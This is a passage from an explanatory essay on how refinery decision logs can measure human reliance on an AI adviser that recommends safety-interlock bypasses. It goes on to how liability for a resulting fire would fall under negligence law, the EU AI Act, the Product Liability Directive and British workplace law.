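A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the advice completely. In the log entry described earlier, the supervisor was 60% sure that the transmitter was drifting before reading the advice and 80% sure afterwards. The AI adviser gave no figure, but suppose it had put the chance of drift at 90%. The weight of advice would then be (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 0.67. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out a simple rule for combining estimates, under which this weight would mean that the supervisor treated the advice as twice as precise as their first judgement.

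A plant can calculate this ratio for one person on one night without knowing anybody's error rate. But the ratio attributes the whole change to the advice. Between the two estimates, the operators had also told the supervisor that nobody had changed the feed or the pumps, which probably accounted for some of the 20 points. To separate the two influences, the supervisor would have to record another estimate after speaking to the operators and before reading the advice.

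*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* warns that the ratio becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the supervisor had started at 88% and ended at 80%, the weight would be −4, which means very little. The weight would be undefined for a supervisor who started at exactly 90%, because the denominator would be zero.

Many AI advisers will recommend "bypass" or "do not bypass" without giving a probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with yes-or-no AI recommendations, used each participant's answers to estimate the threshold that person took a recommendation to imply. Participants gave the AI more weight if they thought it more accurate, and less if they were more confident in their own first estimate. Estimating a personal threshold takes repeated answers from the same person, so a single bypass decision would not be enough.

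A person's weight of advice also differs from the average effect of giving advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), investors chose a pension portfolio, received a recommendation and could then revise their choice. The mean weight of advice was 0.41, or 0.51 without the 77 investors who changed nothing. Comparing groups that received different recommendations gave an average causal effect of 0.368.

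### What a log can show in practice

Calculating weight of advice requires a judgement recorded before the supervisor saw the advice, and most existing records won't include one. If the log contains only a recommendation at 02:06 and an approval at 02:11, the supervisor may have been persuaded by the recommendation, may have already agreed with it, or may have approved it without thinking about it.

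A plant can partly make up for this by comparing groups of harmless test requests. Suppose signatories approve 90 of 100 requests when they see advice to bypass, and 70 of 100 similar requests when they see no advice. If the advice never leads anyone to refuse a request they would otherwise have approved, about 20 of the 90 approvals (22%) depended on it. The log can't show which 20, so an investigator still wouldn't know whether the approval before the fire was one of them.

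Some advice influences a decision before anyone agrees or disagrees with it, because it narrows the options. Suppose the AI adviser lists drift, a loose wire and a blocked sensing pipe as possible causes, and the supervisor picks the loose wire. The log will record an override, and the entropy measure will count the choice as the supervisor's own contribution, even though the model supplied every option and left out the strainer.

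In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how narrowing people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone and choose an action in ten emergencies. The interface always displayed six actions, but an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Every action in the final emergency led to a crash. Afterwards, people with one selectable action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and had less effect on the crash. Whether people had two, four or six selectable actions made no significant difference.

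People therefore seem to feel responsible even when they have very little choice, so feeling responsible is weak evidence of real control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering choices that don't matter. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in under 2% of decisions. The participants were not experts and nothing real was at stake, so trained signatories may react differently.

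The decision log can record the list that the supervisor saw and any options that the software removed by a fixed rule. It can't record causes that the model never produced, but a reviewer can find some of them by comparing the list with the causes of low flow in the plant's hazard analysis.

When the model drafts the risk assessment and the supervisor signs it, the log can keep both versions and mark every change. The number of words changed is a poor measure of the supervisor's contribution. If the supervisor changed six words out of 400, 98.5% of the text is still the model's, but one of those changes may have cut the bypass from eight hours to four, which matters more than the other 394 words. The log can't show whether the supervisor carefully agreed with the unchanged sentences or didn't read them. The model's draft may also contain the supervisor's own idea. If the supervisor typed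 "looks like drift again, write it up", the resulting paragraph about drift is the supervisor's diagnosis in the model's words, and only the prompt would show that.

Long exchanges make it even harder to tell who contributed which idea. The entropy measure assumes that advice comes first and a decision follows, but over a dozen messages the supervisor's questions shape the model's answers, which shape the next questions. A supervisor who asks "Could it be drift? It drifted in March" may receive a confident diagnosis of drift and then treat it as independent support.

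A complete transcript shows who mentioned each cause first. With an archived copy of the model, investigators could also rerun an exchange without the leading question and see whether the diagnosis changes. They could test only one exchange at a time, because they could not find out how the supervisor would have replied to a different answer. The transcript will also lack anything the supervisor worked out with a colleague in the corridor.

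Model updates make any measure that pools many decisions less reliable, because the entropy calculation assumes that the person and the system stay the same. Suppose a vendor updates the model halfway through the year. In the balanced example, if the supervisor agrees with the old version 99% of the time and with the new one 90% of the time, causal responsibility rises from 0.08 to 0.47. Pooling the whole year gives 0.31, which is wrong for both halves. The plant can separate the two periods if the log records version numbers, but a signatory who handles 50 requests a year then has only about 25 in each. The log also can't show whether the supervisor overrode the new version more often because it was worse or because it was unfamiliar.

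Habits are the hardest influence to trace, because they build up over months and affect the judgements that are supposed to be independent. A supervisor who has read "probable transmitter drift" 40 times may start writing "drift" before seeing any advice. If the first and final estimates are then the same, the weight of advice is zero and the supervisor appears completely independent, even though the supervisor's expectations came from the AI adviser. The laboratory study of the rectangles does not help here, because it lasted only 200 trials and left out the practice trials to exclude the effects of learning.

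Over several years of log entries, a supervisor's first judgements could move towards the AI adviser's usual answers, while written reasons get shorter and approvals get faster. This pattern could come from deference to the adviser, but it would also appear if the supervisor had correctly learned that most falling readings on this furnace come from bad transmitters. Test requests with a clogged strainer could help tell the two apart, because a supervisor who has learned to diagnose the furnace should still notice that the burners are using less fuel.

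## Who is held to account after an accident

In another hypothetical case, the strainer upstream of furnace A really is clogging, but the AI adviser diagnoses a drifting transmitter and recommends a four-hour bypass. The supervisor approves the bypass at 02:11. The engineer reads the adviser's summary on a phone and approves the bypass at 02:14. The technician sets it at 02:30. At 04:40 the strainer blocks completely. The operator at the second gauge sees the needle fall but doesn't reach the fuel valve in time. A tube splits, and the fire badly burns the operator.

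The control system's records show that fuel use had dropped by 24% before anyone signed. The decision log shows that the AI adviser never received the fuel data and that neither signatory filled in the field for a first judgement.

Legal responsibility for paying compensation or facing punishment doesn't have to match how much each person contributed to the accident. An engineer who added almost nothing to the decision may still be the easiest person to sue or prosecute.

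### The two signatories

The supervisor and the engineer each owe reasonable care, which means doing what a competent person in the same post would do before signing. Looking up the fuel use takes a few minutes and needs no special skill. The log is evidence against the engineer, who approved within three minutes and recorded no measurement. It could also help the engineer if the saved screen image shows that the phone displayed only a summary and the form had no field for a measurement.

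Devitt, who writes about military teams that use AI, sets conditions for moral blame that fit this case well. To be blamed, people must know the situation, be able to intervene and be free to decide. Those who were misinformed are not to blame unless their own actions kept them from being properly informed. The engineer's case would probably depend on that exception, which covers an engineer who could have opened the fuel chart on the phone but didn't. An engineer whose phone had no access to the chart has a better defence, but could still have refused to sign.

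The supervisor was in the control room with the fuel data on a nearby screen, so they cannot use that defence. Their best evidence would be a written reason showing that they made some checks, such as asking the operators about feed and pumps.

### The employer

The refinery's owner chose the procedure, the staffing and the AI adviser. In many legal systems an employer must also pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work.

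American courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula named after Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to people who oversee AI systems.

The numbers from earlier sections can fill in the formula. A separate flow measurement cut the wrong bypasses from 4.8 to 1.0 per 1,000 recommendations, a reduction of 0.0038 for each one. If one wrong bypass in ten led to a fire as costly as the $95 million explosion at Shell's plant, then

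P × L = 0.0038 × 0.1 × $95,000,000 ≈ $36,000

for each recommendation. If it costs $500 to send the engineer to the furnace, the employer should plainly have done so. The precaution remains worthwhile unless fewer than about one wrong bypass in 700 ends in such a fire.

Htin warns that the formula fails when the AI detects patterns that people can't perceive, such as faint signs of a tumour, because no amount of effort would let the overseer check the answer. At the furnace, the overseer can check it with a meter clamped to the pipe, so this problem doesn't arise.

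Months of earlier log entries may matter more to the employer's case than the entry for the night of the fire. If 300 earlier approvals each took under three minutes, the managers had evidence of a habit of quick approval and did nothing about it. An employer that collects approval times but never reads them could be worse off in court than one that never collected them. Records showing that the employer planted test requests, and made changes after people failed them, would help its defence.

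### The supplier and the integrator

The supplier sold the AI adviser, and the integrator connected it to the plant's data. Much of what they owe the refinery depends on their contracts. CISA and its partner agencies advise plant owners to agree each party's role with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. The agencies also want vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice. If another refinery had reported in the spring that a clogged strainer was misdiagnosed as drift, and the supplier had kept quiet about it, the supplier's emails would be stronger evidence than anything in the plant's log.

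The log records what the model received, which helps to separate the supplier's errors from the integrator's. Here the model had no fuel data, so investigators would look at whoever decided which data to connect. That could be the integrator, or a refinery manager who refused to pay for the connection, and only the contract and the correspondence could show which.

The Hand formula also counts against the decision not to connect the fuel data. In the earlier example, connecting the data cut wrong bypasses from 4.8 to 1.2 per 1,000 recommendations. Under the same assumptions about fires, that reduction is worth about $34 million over 1,000 recommendations, enough to justify the connection even if the cable cost a great deal.

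### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems. It calls the supplier a provider and the employer a deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | At the furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life | Would cover the AI adviser's operation, but not what the engineer thought |
| 14 | Supplier | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively, stay aware of automation bias and reject the output | Would cover the phone screen that displayed only a summary |
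| 14(5) | Employer | Two competent people who separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it | Doesn't apply, because it covers only remote biometric identification |
| 19 | Supplier | Keeping the automatic logs it controls for at least six months | Would cover logs on the supplier's servers |
| 26 | Employer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | Would cover the engineer's training, right to refuse and working conditions |

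Six months is a short time to keep logs that an accident inquiry may need. The Chemical Safety Board published its final report on the Shell explosion more than 15 months after the explosion. A company would normally preserve the entry for the night of the accident, but it could already have deleted the earlier entries that show a habit.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They note that the Act mentions automation bias only among the supplier's duties, although the employer controls many of its causes, including workload and training. They argue that courts could read Article 26 as giving employers a similar duty for the causes they control.

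Proving that automation bias affected one decision would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, while a legal case may be about only one. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the time stamps for signs of inattention. The engineer's three minutes would be such a sign, but could be due to tiredness, hurry or too much trust in the AI adviser.

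The integrator may also have the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a company takes on those duties if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An integrator that turned a document search tool into a high-risk bypass adviser would therefore have a provider's duties, even if another company had trained the model.

### Whether a bypass adviser is a safety component

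These duties apply only if the AI adviser counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil refining isn't on that list, so the adviser at furnace A falls outside the entry, however dangerous its mistakes are.

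The same adviser could count as a high-risk system in a gas-fired power station. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, adds the condition that the station's operator must have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Identical software could therefore be high-risk at one power station and not at another.

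It remains unclear whether a system that only advises can be a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives two examples from the draft that are classified differently, and a bypass adviser fits both. AI that detects anomalies on an electricity grid and supports decisions about critical functions, including shutdown procedures, is high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check, and so only "enriches" the operator's decision, is not.

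The best argument for leaving the AI adviser out comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, which amends the Act. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function only if the supplier intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. A supplier could therefore describe its product as a maintenance assistant that avoids unnecessary shutdowns.

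The arguments for including a bypass adviser in the high-risk category are stronger. The amended definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still covers a component whose failure endangers people or property. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't keep a system out of the category. The Commission excludes a gas pipeline maintenance tool partly because the pipeline's existing safety systems keep working independently, whereas a bypass adviser recommends switching a safety system off.

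A product sold specifically to judge whether a bypass is safe should therefore count as a safety component, and a general document search tool should not. This is only an interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the text means.

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

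Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules through further legislation that applies from 2 August 2028. An AI adviser built into a machine's safety controls could come under those rules instead.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald, unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private power company that installed a bypass adviser in November 2027 might therefore never have these duties. Replacing the underlying language model could count as a significant change, so the company has a reason to keep an outdated one.

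### The revised Product Liability Directive

An operator burned in the accident may have a quicker route to compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies at both refineries and power stations. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An AI adviser placed on the market before then stays under the 1985 directive.

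Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless. The refinery couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its furnace, because only individuals can claim and damage to property used solely for business isn't covered.

Under Article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. If the defendant refuses to comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

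Article 10 also helps the claimant when a case is technically very complex. Htin writes that the court must then presume that the AI caused the harm if the victim would have excessive difficulty explaining how, but the directive also requires the claimant to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Investigators could provide such evidence by showing that the archived model repeatedly diagnoses drift when run on several past strainer faults.

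The operator might still struggle to get the decision log. Article 9 covers evidence held by the defendant, so if the operator sues only the supplier, national court rules would decide whether the refinery had to hand over its log. The supplier may also have deleted its own logs before the claim, because a claimant usually has three years to sue but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

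The supplier might argue that wrong advice is not a defective product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not made defective by a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument looks weaker for an AI adviser, since software is a product under the new directive and the refinery bought the adviser to diagnose faults.

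### The same fire in Britain

British workplace law applies whether or not the AI adviser is a safety component. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff, and other people their work affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. If prosecutors charge the refinery, section 40 requires it to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable. A log with two blank judgements and no fuel data would make that very hard to prove.

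Prosecutors could also charge the supervisor and the engineer, because section 7 requires employees to take reasonable care for the safety of others. Section 37 would let prosecutors charge a director or manager whose neglect contributed to the company's offence, such as one who knew about the three-minute approvals and ignored them.

The supplier's position is less certain. Section 6 places duties on those who design or supply articles for use at work, but it was written for equipment, and it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts as an article. The supplier might instead fall under the general duty to protect people outside a company's workforce.

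This law already applies to both refineries and power stations, but it doesn't specify what an AI system has to log or for how long. A company may therefore find out only at trial that its records were inadequate. The AI Act is more specific about logs but covers far fewer plants.

### The dispute over signatures

Requiring a named person to sign makes clear in advance who must check. An engineer who knows this has a reason to look at the fuel use, and investigators know whom to ask. The signature also makes it harder for a company to claim that "the system" decided. CISA and its partners write that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They add that humans also make the tools that keep plants safe, so the statement applies to designers and managers as well as to the person who signs.

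The main objection is that the signatory may take the blame for a system they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments suggested the reactor had too much water. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Many early accounts blamed the operators.

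In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the official findings, as reviewed in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for most of that time, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes with nothing to do. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide and did not charge Uber. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on the driver, but Htin notes that Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, so the company paid at least some of the compensation.

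The engineer at the refinery had hours to check the diagnosis. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for a signatory in most bypass decisions. A signatory who lacked data, training or the freedom to refuse has a much better excuse, but people may still judge them harshly, as the managers at the dairy judged a colleague who followed a false alert.

### Clear responsibility or clear explanations

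Chiodo and colleagues argue that designers of human oversight face an unavoidable trade-off. In what they call trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In an endpoint action, the person makes one real choice at the end. In an involved interaction, the person and the machine exchange information many times before reaching a result.

An "approve" button under the AI adviser's recommendation is a trivial form of monitoring, because everyone can see who pressed it but not the reasoning behind the recommendation. If the supervisor and the adviser instead exchange a dozen messages, the log records much more of the reasoning, but it is harder to tell who contributed which idea and therefore harder to assign responsibility.

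The argument is theoretical, and Chiodo and colleagues didn't measure the trade-off. They also treat responsibility as clear if investigators can link the outcome to one person's act. An "approve" button makes that link easy to establish, but holding the person who pressed it responsible can be unfair, because they may have had no way to find the error. Recording each signatory's judgement before the advice appears makes the trade-off less severe, because investigators can compare that record with what followed, however long the later exchange is.

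Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction despite the difficulty, and suggest how courts could handle it. In 2006, Britain's highest court ruled on cases of workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the court made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A court could similarly divide the cost of the fire between the refinery, the supplier and the integrator.

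Parliament reversed that ruling for mesothelioma within months, because a worker whose former employer had gone bankrupt lost that employer's share of the compensation. The injured operator would face the same risk if the AI supplier were a small company with little insurance. It would be fairer to let the operator recover full compensation from any one of the responsible companies, and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

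### What would make a signature fair

The crumple-zone objection supports changing the signatory's position more than it supports abolishing the signature. Signatories need the authority to refuse to sign and enough time to check what they are signing, and the supplier needs to have duties of its own.

A plant can strengthen the authority to refuse by making refusal easier than approval. An approval would still need a measured value and a written reason, but the form could accept a refusal with one tap. This would cause some unnecessary shutdowns. Somebody could also compare the log with staff records to check whether people who refused later lost shifts or promotions.

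The staffing plan, as well as the procedure, has to allow time for checks. An engineer who is on call for three units and has to start work again at seven can't realistically drive to the furnace for every request. The employer sets that workload, so it should be held accountable for the checks that the workload prevents.

For suppliers, Htin proposes that courts presume negligence after an unexplained harm unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised risk standard. This would give suppliers a strong reason to test for strainer faults before selling the product. But a supplier could assemble a perfect compliance file for a model that nobody had tested on a refinery furnace. Evidence of tests on the faults that matter at the plant would be a better defence.

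### Logs for learning and logs for discipline

Staff learn most from the log when they record doubts and mistakes honestly, but after a fire, a prosecutor or a manager may use the same entries against them. Aviation has dealt with this conflict for decades, mainly by collecting honest accounts separately from the official records.

In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run the system since 1976, so the reports don't go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates these workers. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

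Denmark provides some evidence that people report more mistakes when the law protects them. A law passed in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, said that it received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't all be attributed to the protection. The increase shows that the people responsible for safety knew more, but it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

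A refinery could copy the separation. The decision log would hold the facts that investigators need, including who signed, when, and what they had measured. The person who signed could then explain why, for example "I signed because I had been up since five", in a confidential report to somebody outside the line of management. These reports would be most useful after near misses, such as when an interlock was wrongly bypassed but the flow never fell. After a fire, the aviation protections would not apply either, and a court could still demand the reports.

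Anonymity is much harder to protect at a refinery than in a national scheme. If furnace A has two night supervisors, everybody will know who wrote the report. Several companies could pool their reports through an industry body, which would also collect more examples of rare faults such as clogged strainers. The AI supplier should receive the pooled reports too, with the plant's name removed, because it can correct the model for all its customers.

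Managers must still be able to use some entries in the decision log as grounds for discipline, or people could falsify it without consequences. A workable rule would let managers punish invented measurements, shared passwords and unapproved bypasses, but not refusals, stated doubts or honest misdiagnoses. Managers would have to follow this rule even after an expensive accident.
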